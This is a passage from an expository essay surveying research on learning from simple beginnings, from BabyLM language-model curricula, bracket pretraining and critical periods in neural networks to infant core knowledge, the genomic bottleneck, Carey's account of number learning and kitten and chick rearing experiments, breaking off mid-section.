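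*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that curriculum learning was again the most popular approach in the second round. The third round limited models in the main track to about ten readings of the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were still the most common approach, but the best entries changed the network or the training task. One successful model was trained on the hidden words it predicted least accurately, so the difficulty depended on what the model had learned rather than on a list prepared in advance.

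The third round's organisers wanted to test models by giving them tasks in a prompt, without further training, but the models couldn't reliably learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits needed for this appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An entry to the accompanying workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. With today's methods, training on as many words as a child encounters can produce good grammar but not the general abilities of large language models. Children also see, touch and talk back, which these models mostly can't.

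The fourth round, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. One entry, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), used a staged curriculum in which the model was trained on its text six times as separate lines and then four times as whole documents. It scored 8.5 points higher than a similar model without the curriculum on a test that includes questions and dialogue, but slightly lower on the main grammar test.

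Experiments outside the competition help explain these mixed results. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) used articles from Simple Wikipedia, which people deliberately write in easy English. Mixing them with ordinary articles in random order didn't improve a small model overall, but presenting them first did. Presenting them last made learning worse. Curricula based on automatic measures of difficulty were no better than a random order. Human judgments of simplicity evidently reflected something that the automatic measures missed.

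A curriculum can also seem to help because it leaves out bad examples. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this by taking the text a model had read up to the point where it performed best, shuffling it and training again. The shuffled text gave better results than a random selection from all the text, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The ordered version gave better results still, so the order also helped.

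The largest gains came from sorting training examples by how much each one influences the model during training, an order that no teacher would have chosen by reading the text. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) estimated this influence and found that the best schedules beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of network and 4.62 for another. Examples with more influence tended to be easier, but the researchers suspect that the gains come from the mechanics of training and have little to do with imitating a child's development.

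The order of training text seems to matter less for larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models passed through the same phases of learning. The curricula made training more stable in the smaller models, and this advantage shrank in the larger ones. This agrees with Rohde and Plaut's explanation, because a network with enough capacity can find the easy regularities on its own in text of mixed difficulty.

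### Brackets before English

A curriculum in ordinary language begins with easier examples of the final task, but a network can also practice first on something that isn't language. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), researchers tested what such practice contributes. They trained a GPT-2-sized network on artificial sequences with one kind of structure until it had learned that structure. They then gave it a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque and measured how well it predicted the text. The network's design stayed the same, so any difference in results between structures had to come from the practice.

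Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* to find out which artificial languages help most. Sequences of brackets are one example. In "( [ ] )", one pair sits inside another, much as a clause sits inside a sentence. In "( [ ) ]", the pairs cross, which is rarer in human languages. To predict the sequence, a network has to remember which brackets are still open, which resembles remembering a subject until its verb arrives.

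The researchers expected an artificial language to help if it had the kinds of long-distance connection found in human languages and the network could learn its rules in full. Languages that met both conditions gave the best results. A model with 1 billion parameters that began with such a language reached the same error with a third fewer tokens than the roughly 1.6 billion tokens of text it would otherwise train on. It was also better at generalising grammatical rules.

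The artificial sequences reduced the error more than the same amount of additional English would have, so extra practice alone can't explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues also found that attention heads, the parts of a language model that connect one word to another, had developed during the training on brackets, and that the model still depended on them for grammar after learning English. People chose the artificial languages, but a generator for brackets takes only a few lines of code, so it adds very little to the length of the starting program.

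Similar experiments with cellular automata show that the beginning can be too simple for this to work. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) used automata like those in Finzi and colleagues' work, where a short rule determines the next row of 0s and 1s from the current one. The researchers trained a separate language model on each of many rules and then tested the models on other tasks, including reasoning puzzles and predicting chess moves. They grouped the rules by the patterns they produce:

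| Patterns | Example | Value as preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform or repeating | Rule 15 | Low |
| Chaotic | Rule 30 | Low |
| Structured but complex | Rule 54 | Highest |

When the patterns were simple, models often found a trivial method that used only the current row. With complex patterns, they learned to use earlier rows too. The researchers suggest that this habit of combining information over time is what transfers to other tasks, but they haven't proved it. The ranking matches Finzi and colleagues' measurements of how much structure a learner can find in these three rules.

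*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) extends the idea to automata whose rule is a small neural network. The older elementary automata have only 256 possible rules, whereas small networks can produce an enormous variety of patterns, so designers could adjust the difficulty of the practice data much more finely.

### Starting parameters that favour learnable languages

Instead of choosing what a network practises first, researchers can choose its starting parameters directly. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wanted a network with the strong inductive bias of a hand-built statistical model, which can learn a simple artificial language from a few examples, but without giving up the flexibility of a neural network. Their method repeats four steps:

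1. The program invents a language at random, with a preference for languages that a short combination of building blocks can describe.
2. It copies the network's starting parameters and trains the copy on some sentences from that language.
3. It tests the copy on other sentences from the same language.
4. It changes the original starting parameters slightly, so that a copy trained in the same way would have done better.

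Training on many invented languages produces starting parameters that contain no particular language but make languages of this kind easy to learn. The network otherwise has the same design, capacity and learning procedure as an ordinary one. It learned a new artificial language from only a few examples about as well as the hand-built model did, while an ordinary network needed much more data.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on more than 8 million words of English that adults had spoken to children. The network with the special starting parameters again did better, but only slightly. A good bias helps most when examples are scarce, and after training on millions of words a network has learned most of what the bias would have supplied. The bias counts as built-in knowledge, although nobody had to write down the grammar of a human language.

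These results weaken the idea that the only options are blank networks and minds with hand-written subsystems, because a short program can give a network a useful bias by training it first on simple material. This training takes computing time, and people still have to decide what kinds of language the program should generate.

### Early blur and permanent damage

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) found that a poor start to training can also do lasting harm, whereas in all of the experiments above it mostly wasted time. They trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. At first they blurred the pictures by shrinking each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then switched to clear pictures and trained the network for another 160 rounds, which would normally be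 plenty.

The network recovered if the blur ended early enough, but blur that lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 rounds left it permanently worse. It made mistakes on about 6.4% of new pictures after normal training, but on more than 18% when the blur had lasted 140 rounds. Further training on clear pictures didn't repair the damage. The same amount of blur did much less harm when it came later in training.

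Networks that began with upside-down pictures or mixed-up category names recovered almost completely. In both cases the early pictures still had sharp edges and fine textures, so the network could keep its detectors for these and relearn only how to use them. Even pure noise did less lasting damage than blur. A network has nothing to learn from noise, but it can make real progress on blurred pictures with detectors that ignore fine detail.

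Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on the exact values of its parameters. This dependence rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur while the dependence was high. They concluded that a network first absorbs a lot of information and then reorganises it, after which some of its connections are hard to change. A simpler network that learned handwritten digits with parameter changes of constant size also had a critical period, so critical periods do not depend on the common practice of making these changes smaller as training goes on, which would give late examples less effect.

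In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, so it doesn't require anything like a brain. Whether early damage lasted depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

Early training can also harm learners that collect their own experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot's control program very heavily on its first few experiences. Training then continued as normal, but the program never learned to make the robot run well, even with a great deal of new experience. In another experiment, they gave the experience collected by a failing program to an untrained copy of the same network, which learned quickly. This showed that the data was good enough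 and that the program had failed because of what early training had done to its network.

A simple remedy is to periodically reset some of the network's layers to random values and let them relearn from stored experience. Performance drops briefly after each reset, then often rises above its earlier level. A learner without stored experience can't recover this way, because a reset also destroys what those layers had learned.

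### Networks that gradually stop learning

A bootstrapping system has to keep learning long after its first tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that standard networks can lose this ability. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks were about equally difficult, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done about equally well on all of them.

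At first, experience with earlier tasks could help the network learn new ones, but later it learned new tasks less and less well. In an earlier version of the study, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers to learn useful features. The researchers tested the network on the task it had just practised, so forgetting older tasks doesn't explain the decline.

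They also trained a network on pictures of five kinds of object and added five more kinds at a time until there were 100. At first, the network that kept learning did better than one that started again from random parameters at each step. By the end it was 5 percentage points worse, although both networks had seen the same pictures.

Many units in the failing networks had stopped responding to any input, others had become nearly redundant, and the parameters had grown large. Random starting parameters are small and varied, which makes a network easy to change in many directions, but ordinary training gradually reduces this variety. A blank network is therefore better prepared to learn than one with a long history of unrelated tasks.

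Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring some of that variety. At regular intervals the program finds a few units that contribute little, gives them new random connections, and protects them from being reset again for a while so they have time to become useful. Networks with this change kept learning through thousands of tasks. The method also helped a simulated ant keep adjusting its walk as the ground's friction changed. A simpler method, which shrinks all the parameters slightly and adds a little noise, also preserved much of the ability to learn.

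*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested remedies in combination, because plasticity loss has several causes that can act separately. Two common techniques worked well together. One keeps the signals inside each layer within a normal range, and the other steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. Such methods are easy to add, so plasticity loss is a reason to design a self-improving learner carefully, but it is weak evidence that the learner must stall.

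### Copying the development of infant vision

Human infants start with blurred vision and usually end up seeing very well, which seems to contradict Achille and colleagues' result. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang and colleagues, 2018) found that early blur can help networks too. They trained a network to recognise faces, first in blurred pictures and then in clear ones. It recognised faces better across a wide range of blur than a network trained only on clear ones, and it developed detectors that cover larger areas of the picture. They started from research on patients treated for cataracts, who miss the normal period of blurred vision.

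Achille and colleagues tested recognition of clear pictures after long, severe blur, whereas Vogelsang and colleagues tested how well recognition holds up when the pictures vary. A short period of blur did little harm in Achille and colleagues' experiment. The benefit of starting with blur also depends on what the pictures show. Jang and Tong (2021) repeated the blurred-to-clear sequence with faces and with objects. The networks for faces remained robust to blur, but those for objects lost their robustness once they had trained on clear pictures, probably because fine texture is a convenient shortcut for recognising objects.

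Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated infant development more completely in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*. They used decades of research on human eyesight to work out how sharpness and sensitivity to contrast and colour change between birth and adulthood. They then filtered a network's training pictures to follow the same changes over the course of training.

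In one test, Lu and colleagues used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In an earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues, people chose the shape (here, "cat") about 96% of the time and a standard network about 22%. The network with the developmental training relied on shape more than any earlier model that Lu and colleagues knew of. It was also better at recognising abstract shapes in cluttered scenes, coped better with distorted pictures, and was harder to fool with small changes designed to cause mistakes. In these respects it beat much larger models that had trained on far more pictures.

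This is the clearest case in which a simplified start made a system more robust, and the reason is similar to Elman's explanation. Weak early vision hides fine texture, so the network has to rely on shape, which remains a good guide when the texture appears. The network was harder to fool but not immune, and recognising pictures is a narrow skill compared with general capability.

### What separates a useful beginning from a harmful one

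A simple beginning helps when the network learns something from it that the later task still needs and that it might otherwise miss. Language models trained first on brackets learn to keep track of distant connections, and networks that start with weak vision learn to rely more on shape. Simplification does little when the network would have learned the easy regularities first anyway, which is probably why so many BabyLM curricula made no difference. It does harm when the early material favours a solution that is wrong or incomplete for the final task, as when a case is missing from XOR, especially if the early training is long.

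In these experiments, the lasting damage came from a poor environment that continued long enough for the learner to adapt to it, not from starting with little knowledge. The networks in the blur experiments started with random parameters, and they would have learned normally if the clear pictures had come sooner. Nikishin and colleagues' fresh copy succeeded because it had less knowledge than the network it replaced.

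## What infants start with and how children build new concepts

Psychologists have to infer a newborn's starting knowledge from behaviour, whereas engineers can read a network's starting parameters directly. Psychologists disagree about how much newborns know, and the answer matters because children are the best-documented learners that go on to develop general intelligence.

### Core knowledge

The best-known case for a rich starting system is the core knowledge hypothesis. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants are born with at least six specialised systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and unconsciously, and deal with very general properties. For example, the system for objects leads infants to expect that an object such as a cup will hold together, move along a continuous path and not pass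 through other objects, even if they don't know what cups are for.

Infants can't answer questions, so much of the evidence comes from how long they look at things. An experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then shows two new events. If the infant looks longer at one, that event probably differs more from what the infant had seen or expected.

In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method to find out whether four-month-olds perceive a partly hidden object as a single thing. The infants saw a straight rod with its middle hidden. Once they lost interest, the experimenters uncovered the middle to show either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Infants who had seen the original rod stay still looked equally long at both. Those who had seen its ends move back and forth together looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had expected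 a single rod.

A later version tested whether infants simply connect things whose images move together across their field of view. The infants sat in a moving chair while the rod either moved with them, which kept its image in the same place, or stayed still, which made its image move. They perceived a connected rod only when the rod itself moved, so they were tracking its movement in the room.

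The knowledge these experiments reveal is limited. In another study, ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe take turns appearing from behind a screen. When the screen came down, they were no more surprised to find one object than two, even though they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different.

Infants can also learn a good deal in four months, so experiments with newborns are better evidence of what is innate. Newborns do perceive a connected rod, but only if it moves in rapid jumps. Newly hatched chicks show similar abilities. Together, these findings make the evidence for innate knowledge of objects fairly strong.

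The evidence about social knowledge is weaker. In a well-known experiment, infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another get in its way. They later tended to look at or reach for the helper. Many psychologists concluded that infants prefer those who help, but Spelke herself suggests they may just be curious about the character who ended a series of failures. A large multi-laboratory replication, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found evidence against the preference and concluded that it is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

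In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) make a more general criticism. They accept that Spelke has collected a great deal of evidence, but object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in each infant. Before a mouse's eyes open, its retinas produce patterns of activity like those that moving forward will later cause. Spelke's guess is that similar activity before birth might simulate moving objects and prepare the brain for real ones. If so, infants learn some of their "innate" knowledge in the womb, from practice material that their own nervous systems produce. This would resemble the experiments in which language models were trained on artificial brackets before any English. Producing suitable practice material might also take much less genetic information than specifying the finished knowledge.

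### A brain that mostly learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. He means that the signals from these regions initially help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only as it learns.

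Byrnes doesn't think that the brain regions that learn from scratch are blank slates. Genes still specify how these regions learn, how they connect to each other and how fast each part changes. He would accept even 50,000 different learning procedures as learning from scratch, though he expects far fewer.

The remaining part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem because it supplies the rewards and other signals that direct learning in the rest of the brain. It contains circuits for specific instincts, such as one in mice that detects an approaching bird and makes them run. It can also lead an animal to learn a behaviour that looks innate. Byrnes imagines a bird born with the ability to recognise a good song but not to sing one. Every such bird could learn its species' song by trial and error.

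Byrnes has several reasons for this view. Regions of the cortex that handle vision, sound, movement and language have broadly similar structures, which makes sense if they all run much the same learning procedure on different inputs. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, and he thinks the details of their wiring are random. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals have to learn what those signals mean before they can use them.

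He finds the hypothesis convincing mainly because it has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. This reason is less persuasive to anyone who doesn't accept those explanations. Many evolutionary psychologists reject the hypothesis because they think the cortex contains specialised innate systems.

Byrnes and Spelke could both be right about newborns. Spelke takes newborns' need for jumpy motion in the rod experiment as a sign that they rely on the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. Byrnes expects this part of the brain to work at birth. Evidence that a newborn's cortex contributes useful knowledge before it could have learned anything would count against Byrnes's view, but such evidence is hard to get because the cortex could already be learning in the womb.

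### How much fits into a genome

DNA cannot describe every connection in a human brain, as Patel points out, but it can for some animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them has 302² = 91,204 entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, more than enough for the whole table. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. That is more than 100,000 times the capacity of the genome.

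Anthony Zador, one of the researchers on that study, had called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*. Spiders build webs soon after hatching, so their genes must provide circuits that already work. Zador argued that genomes contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that much of what looks like fast learning in animals depends on evolved structure. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole and doesn't consider that the cortex may start with far less useful structure than the brainstem.

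A wiring rule can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, but a grid can't build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know whether short rules could also produce a network that is good at a particular task. They used a small network as the genome. Given the labels of any two units in a larger network, it outputs the strength of the connection between them. They then repeated three steps:

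1. They trained the larger network briefly on its task.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as it could.
3. They used the small network to generate a new set of connections, and the larger network started the next round with these.

The small network has too few parameters to memorise every connection, so it has to find patterns in them. The table shows how well the larger networks did with connections generated this way, before any further training. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

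| Task | Connections and other parameters | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | About 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

This good start put the photograph network further along the same learning curve but didn't make it learn any faster afterwards. The benefit for other tasks depended on what the genome had stored. A start designed for digits slightly slowed the learning of pictures of clothes. When the researchers moved from photographs to house numbers, compressed versions of the first two layers helped more than exact copies, while the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers probably detect features that many pictures share, and the last layers are specific to the original categories.

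Compression also improved the movement of a simulated cheetah. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned odd ways to move, such as sliding on its back, but with the compressed networks it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. A limit on the size of the genome can therefore favour simple solutions that still work when conditions change. But in these experiments the genome copied what the larger network had learned, whereas evolution can't encode an animal's memories in its genes. The experiments therefore show that short descriptions of useful networks exist, but they don't show that evolution would find them as easily.

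A short description can also take a lot of work to find, which its length doesn't measure. The genome that gave 94% accuracy on digits had only 1,973 parameters, but random values would have been useless, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of training to find good ones. At 750 megabytes, the human genome is about 2,500 times larger than the training program nanochat and nearly 200 times smaller than the trained parameters of a 70-billion-parameter language model. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but all of it comes from a very long history of selection. The human starting system is therefore far from simple, although its genome is much too small to contain most of what an adult knows.

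### Fodor's argument against new concepts

Limited innate knowledge would be a much bigger problem if learning could never take anyone beyond the concepts they started with. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that it can't:

1. To learn a concept, a learner has to form hypotheses about what the concept applies to and test them against examples.
2. A learner can form only hypotheses that its existing concepts can express.
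3. The correct hypothesis must express the very concept that the learner is trying to learn.
4. The learner could therefore express that concept before learning it.

For example, a child might learn the word "brother" by testing the hypothesis that it means a male sibling. To do so, the child must already have the concepts "male" and "sibling", so the child learns a word for a combination they could already have thought of. By this argument, a concept that can't be broken down in this way must be innate.

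The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) uses the name "Mad Dog Nativism" for the extreme conclusion that every concept expressed by a word with no smaller meaningful parts, such as "violin", is innate. Few people believe this, but it isn't obvious which premise of the argument is wrong. If the argument is sound, a system that starts with too few concepts is permanently limited, however much experience it gets.

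### How children learn to count

Carey's main counterexample is the whole numbers. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), she argues that infants have two ways to represent quantity, and that neither can express a number such as exactly fifteen.

The first represents quantities approximately. Seven-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12. Their success depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so they can't tell 14 from 15 either. The second tracks individual objects, but only up to three. One-year-olds who see three objects go into a box reach in until they have found all three, but if they see four go in and get only one back, they don't keep searching.

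Young two-year-olds can recite the number words and even touch objects one by one as they do so, but they don't yet know what most of the words mean. Carey describes the stages that follow by what children do when someone asks them for a number of pennies:

| Words the child understands | What the child gives | Time at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| "One" | One penny when asked for one, and a handful for any other number | 6 to 9 months |
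| "One" and "two" | The right number up to two, and a larger handful for anything higher | Some months |
| "One", "two" and "three" | The right number up to three | Some months |
| All the words it can count with | The right number, apart from occasional mistakes | |

The last step is a sudden change. Before it, a child who has given too many pennies will usually add more when asked to correct the mistake, even after counting them. After it, the child takes some away. In Carey's account, children get there as follows:

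1. They memorise the number words in order, with little idea of what they mean.
2. They connect "one", "two" and "three" with sets of one, two and three objects.
3. They notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set.
4. They conclude that this is true of the whole list, so "seven" means one more than "six".

Carey thinks the child can now represent numbers that it had no way to represent before. The memorised list is essential because it gives the child ordered symbols before the child knows what they mean. Children learn that list from other people. The Pirahã of the Amazon have words for roughly "one", "two" and "many" but no counting list, and Peter Gordon found that they don't represent large exact numbers. Language also affects the earlier stages. Chinese and Japanese don't distinguish singular from plural nouns, and children who speak them learn the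 list as early as English-speaking children but understand "one" several months later.

### A flaw in the counting argument

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that Carey's last step doesn't lead to the whole numbers unless the child already knows how the list continues. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both count to nine and have both concluded that the next word always means one more object. Fran then learns to count past nine in the usual way, while Jan learns to start again after nine, so she calls ten cookies "none" and eleven cookies "one". Jan still follows the rule, because adding a cookie always moves her to the next word. But she has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock.

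Rips and colleagues distinguish the twins' case from the general problem that several conclusions always fit the same evidence. They say the twins aren't choosing between two theories, because neither has yet heard of either way to continue. To get from the rule to the whole numbers, a child has to know that the list goes on forever without repeating, and Carey's steps don't explain how the child learns that.

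Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, tested Carey's idea by building a working model. Their learner sees sets of objects, hears number words and looks for a short program that gives the right word for each set. It can build programs from about fifteen basic operations. These include recognising sets of one, two or three, removing an object from a set, "if", finding the next word in the counting list, and applying the whole program again to a different set. A program that can count needs only a few of them:

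*If the set has one object, say "one". Otherwise, remove an object, apply this program to the rest, and say the word that comes after the answer.*

Given three objects, the program removes one and then another. When a single object is left, it starts at "one" and moves forward two words in the list of number words to get "three". The same program works for any set as long as the list has enough words.

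The model favors programs that are short and fit its input data. Suppose, for illustration, that a separate rule for each number takes 10 bits and the counting program takes 35. Three separate rules take 30 bits, so they are the shorter way to handle sets of up to three. A fourth would bring the total to 40, making the counting program shorter, and that program also gives the meanings of "five", "six" and all the later words without any more bits. The real model responds to the evidence more gradually, but it goes through the same stages as children and makes the same jump after "three" or "four".

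The model can also express Jan's way of counting, and it learns such systems if the evidence supports them. This answers part of the objection, because the model doesn't need a rule against them. But Piantadosi and colleagues gave it the counting list and the ability to find the next word. The model therefore explains how a child could work out what the words on a list mean, but not how the child discovers that the list has no end.

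### What a system can express and what it can reach

The counting model doesn't refute Fodor's conclusion, because its basic operations could express the counting program before the model had learned anything. According to Carey, the philosopher Georges Rey objected to her theory on similar grounds, saying that she doesn't distinguish having a concept from showing that one has it. Whether the child gains a new concept depends on whether "having" a concept means being able to express it in principle or being able to use it.

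A system needs only a few simple rules to be able, in principle, to express any computable concept. The formal language behind the counting model is the lambda calculus, whose rules fit on a page. In its unrestricted form, it can express anything a computer can calculate. If a starting system has something equivalent, Fodor's argument does not put any computable concept out of its reach, even if all its concepts must be combinations of what it started with. The argument is an obstacle only for systems whose basic operations are too limited, as the operations of Laplace's rule are for repeating sequences.

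Finding the right combination is much harder. Fifteen operations can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences of twenty, far too many to search. As with skills that each earn their own reward, smaller steps make the search manageable. A useful program may consist of two useful halves. In that case, a learner that can find each half separately, recognise that it is useful and store it as a single new operation has to search only about 1.2 trillion sequences. It can then use both halves in later programs without having to find them again.

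This kind of learning is a form of bootstrapping because it greatly increases the range of concepts the system can acquire in a lifetime, even though it adds nothing to what the system could express in principle. Legg's theorem still limits which sequences a learner with a short program can predict, but that limit doesn't come from a lack of concepts.

Neural networks also raise doubts about Fodor's first premise. Training gradually produces a pattern that responds to dogs, without stating and testing a hypothesis about what "dog" means. Nothing in the network's random starting parameters works as a concept of a dog. One could still say that the network could express "dog" from the beginning, since some setting of its parameters recognises dogs, but calling the concept innate for that reason leaves "innate" with little meaning.

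### Learning words from one child's recordings

Some researchers have tested how much such a network can learn from a child's own experience. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes how Vong and colleagues (2024) took 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one young child's head and paired what people said to the child with what the camera showed at that moment. In this kind of training, one part of a network turns each picture into a list of numbers and another part does the same for each utterance. The program makes the two lists more similar when the picture and the words belong together and less similar when they don't.

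The network learned which objects many of the words refer to, even though it had a fairly ordinary design with no special systems for objects, agents or word meanings. Sixty-one hours is very little experience. By Byrnes's estimate, a three-month-old has already been awake for 4 million seconds, about 18 times as long. The 2025 study repeated the work using automatic transcripts and a separate model for each of three children. Each child's recordings were enough to learn connections between words and objects, although what people said matched what the child saw more closely for some children than for others.

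However, these networks went through the same recordings hundreds of times in random order, which no child can do. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a system called BabyCL on a single pass through the recordings in their original order. It kept two limited memories, one of pictures and one of pictures with words, and practised on examples from them as it went. BabyCL also learned meaningful connections between words and objects, so hundreds of passes are not essential, though the system still needed to revisit some earlier examples.

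These results are good evidence that a learner can connect words with visible things without built-in concepts of those things, but weaker evidence that children do it that way. A network trained on the recordings benefits from choices it didn't have to make. The child had chosen where to look, perhaps with the help of the innate systems that Spelke and Byrnes describe, and the adults had chosen what to say to a child of that age.

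Knowing which pictures go with "ball" is only a small part of what a toddler knows. Picking out a ball doesn't require knowing that it still exists when it rolls behind a sofa, or that someone who reaches for it wants it. Number words are harder still, because no single picture shows what seven balls, seven claps and seven days have in common. The BabyLM models have good grammar but little general ability. No network trained only on one child's recordings has yet developed anything like that child's general understanding, and 61 hours of watching and listening without being able to act may be too little to tell whether one could.

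## What poor or delayed early experience does to people and animals

Children, kittens and chicks start life with complex brains. If one grows up with too little to see, hear or respond to, only its environment is simple. Studies of early deprivation are therefore relevant to only one of the four meanings of "simple". They don't show how a learner with a short program or a small capacity would do.

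Studies of poor or delayed early experience can show whether a rich learner makes up for a poor beginning once its environment improves. Whether it does depends partly on sensitive periods, stages of development when experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it does later.

### Kittens that saw lines at one angle

Many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, which differs from cell to cell. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) describes an experiment in which Hirsch and Spinelli raised kittens with one eye seeing vertical stripes and the other horizontal ones. They later examined 21 cells that responded to lines. Each responded to only one eye, and all but one preferred an angle close to that of the stripes that eye had seen.

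Blakemore raised other kittens in long cylinders with stripes painted on the walls. According to an article from Caltech, their brains and behaviour both showed a striking deficit, which became obvious when someone tried to get them to play with a stick in a normal room.

According to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, some other laboratories found no cells that responded to the angles the kittens hadn't seen, while others found no effect. These early studies recorded from single cells, so they could easily have missed a change in the cortex as a whole. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999), in *Influence of experience on orientation maps in cat visual cortex*, used imaging that covers a large area of cortex at once, and found that the area responding to the experienced angle had grown by roughly 60%.

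Goggles have a stronger effect than a striped cylinder, probably because they turn with the kitten's head, while a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head and see the stripes at another angle. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* describes kittens that wore goggles from about three weeks of age, with lenses that let through little except vertical lines. Two weeks later, 69% of the cortex that the researchers mapped responded most strongly to angles within 22.5° of vertical. That range covers a quarter of all possible angles, so each degree inside it had almost seven times as much cortex as each degree outside it.

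In *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, kittens wore goggles for two weeks starting at about four weeks of age, and most of their visual cortex came to respond best to the angle they saw through them. Wearing the goggles for two weeks had far less effect when it started after seven weeks of age. The researchers examined the kittens within five hours of removing the goggles, so the results don't show how much the cortex would have recovered with normal vision.

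*Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development* notes that cats and ferrets already have cells that prefer particular angles when they first open their eyes, so the kittens hadn't started with a blank cortex. Even ferrets raised in complete darkness develop these cells. But cells that prefer a particular direction of movement appear only after visual experience. A poor environment can therefore distort an ability that was there from the start, or prevent another from developing.

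### Chicks that saw one object

Chicks can manage with surprisingly little early experience. Soon after hatching they imprint, becoming attached to something they see, normally their mother, and trying to stay near it. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how Justin Wood used imprinting to test what chicks can learn from a single object.

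Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60°. In the second week, one screen showed this object, often from an unfamiliar angle, and the other showed a new object. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the object it knew. The chicks recognised that object from all 11 new ranges of angles, even when the new object looked more like what they had seen in the first week.

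Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that three images of an object, taken 15° apart, were enough for chicks to learn to recognise it from new angles. But some features of the environment were essential. Pandey and colleagues report that chicks form a distorted impression of an object that moves too fast, and also have trouble if it doesn't move smoothly. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

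The chicks' environment was also richer than it sounds. The object made a full turn every six seconds, or about 100,000 turns in a week, and the chick could walk around and see it from different distances and positions. To find out how much information this experience contains, Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 10,000 pictures from the viewpoint of a simulated animal moving through it. They then trained convolutional networks on these pictures without labels for what they showed.

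Five training methods gave scores between 68.5% and 82.6% on the chicks' task, where guessing would give 50%. The networks' design accounted for part of this:

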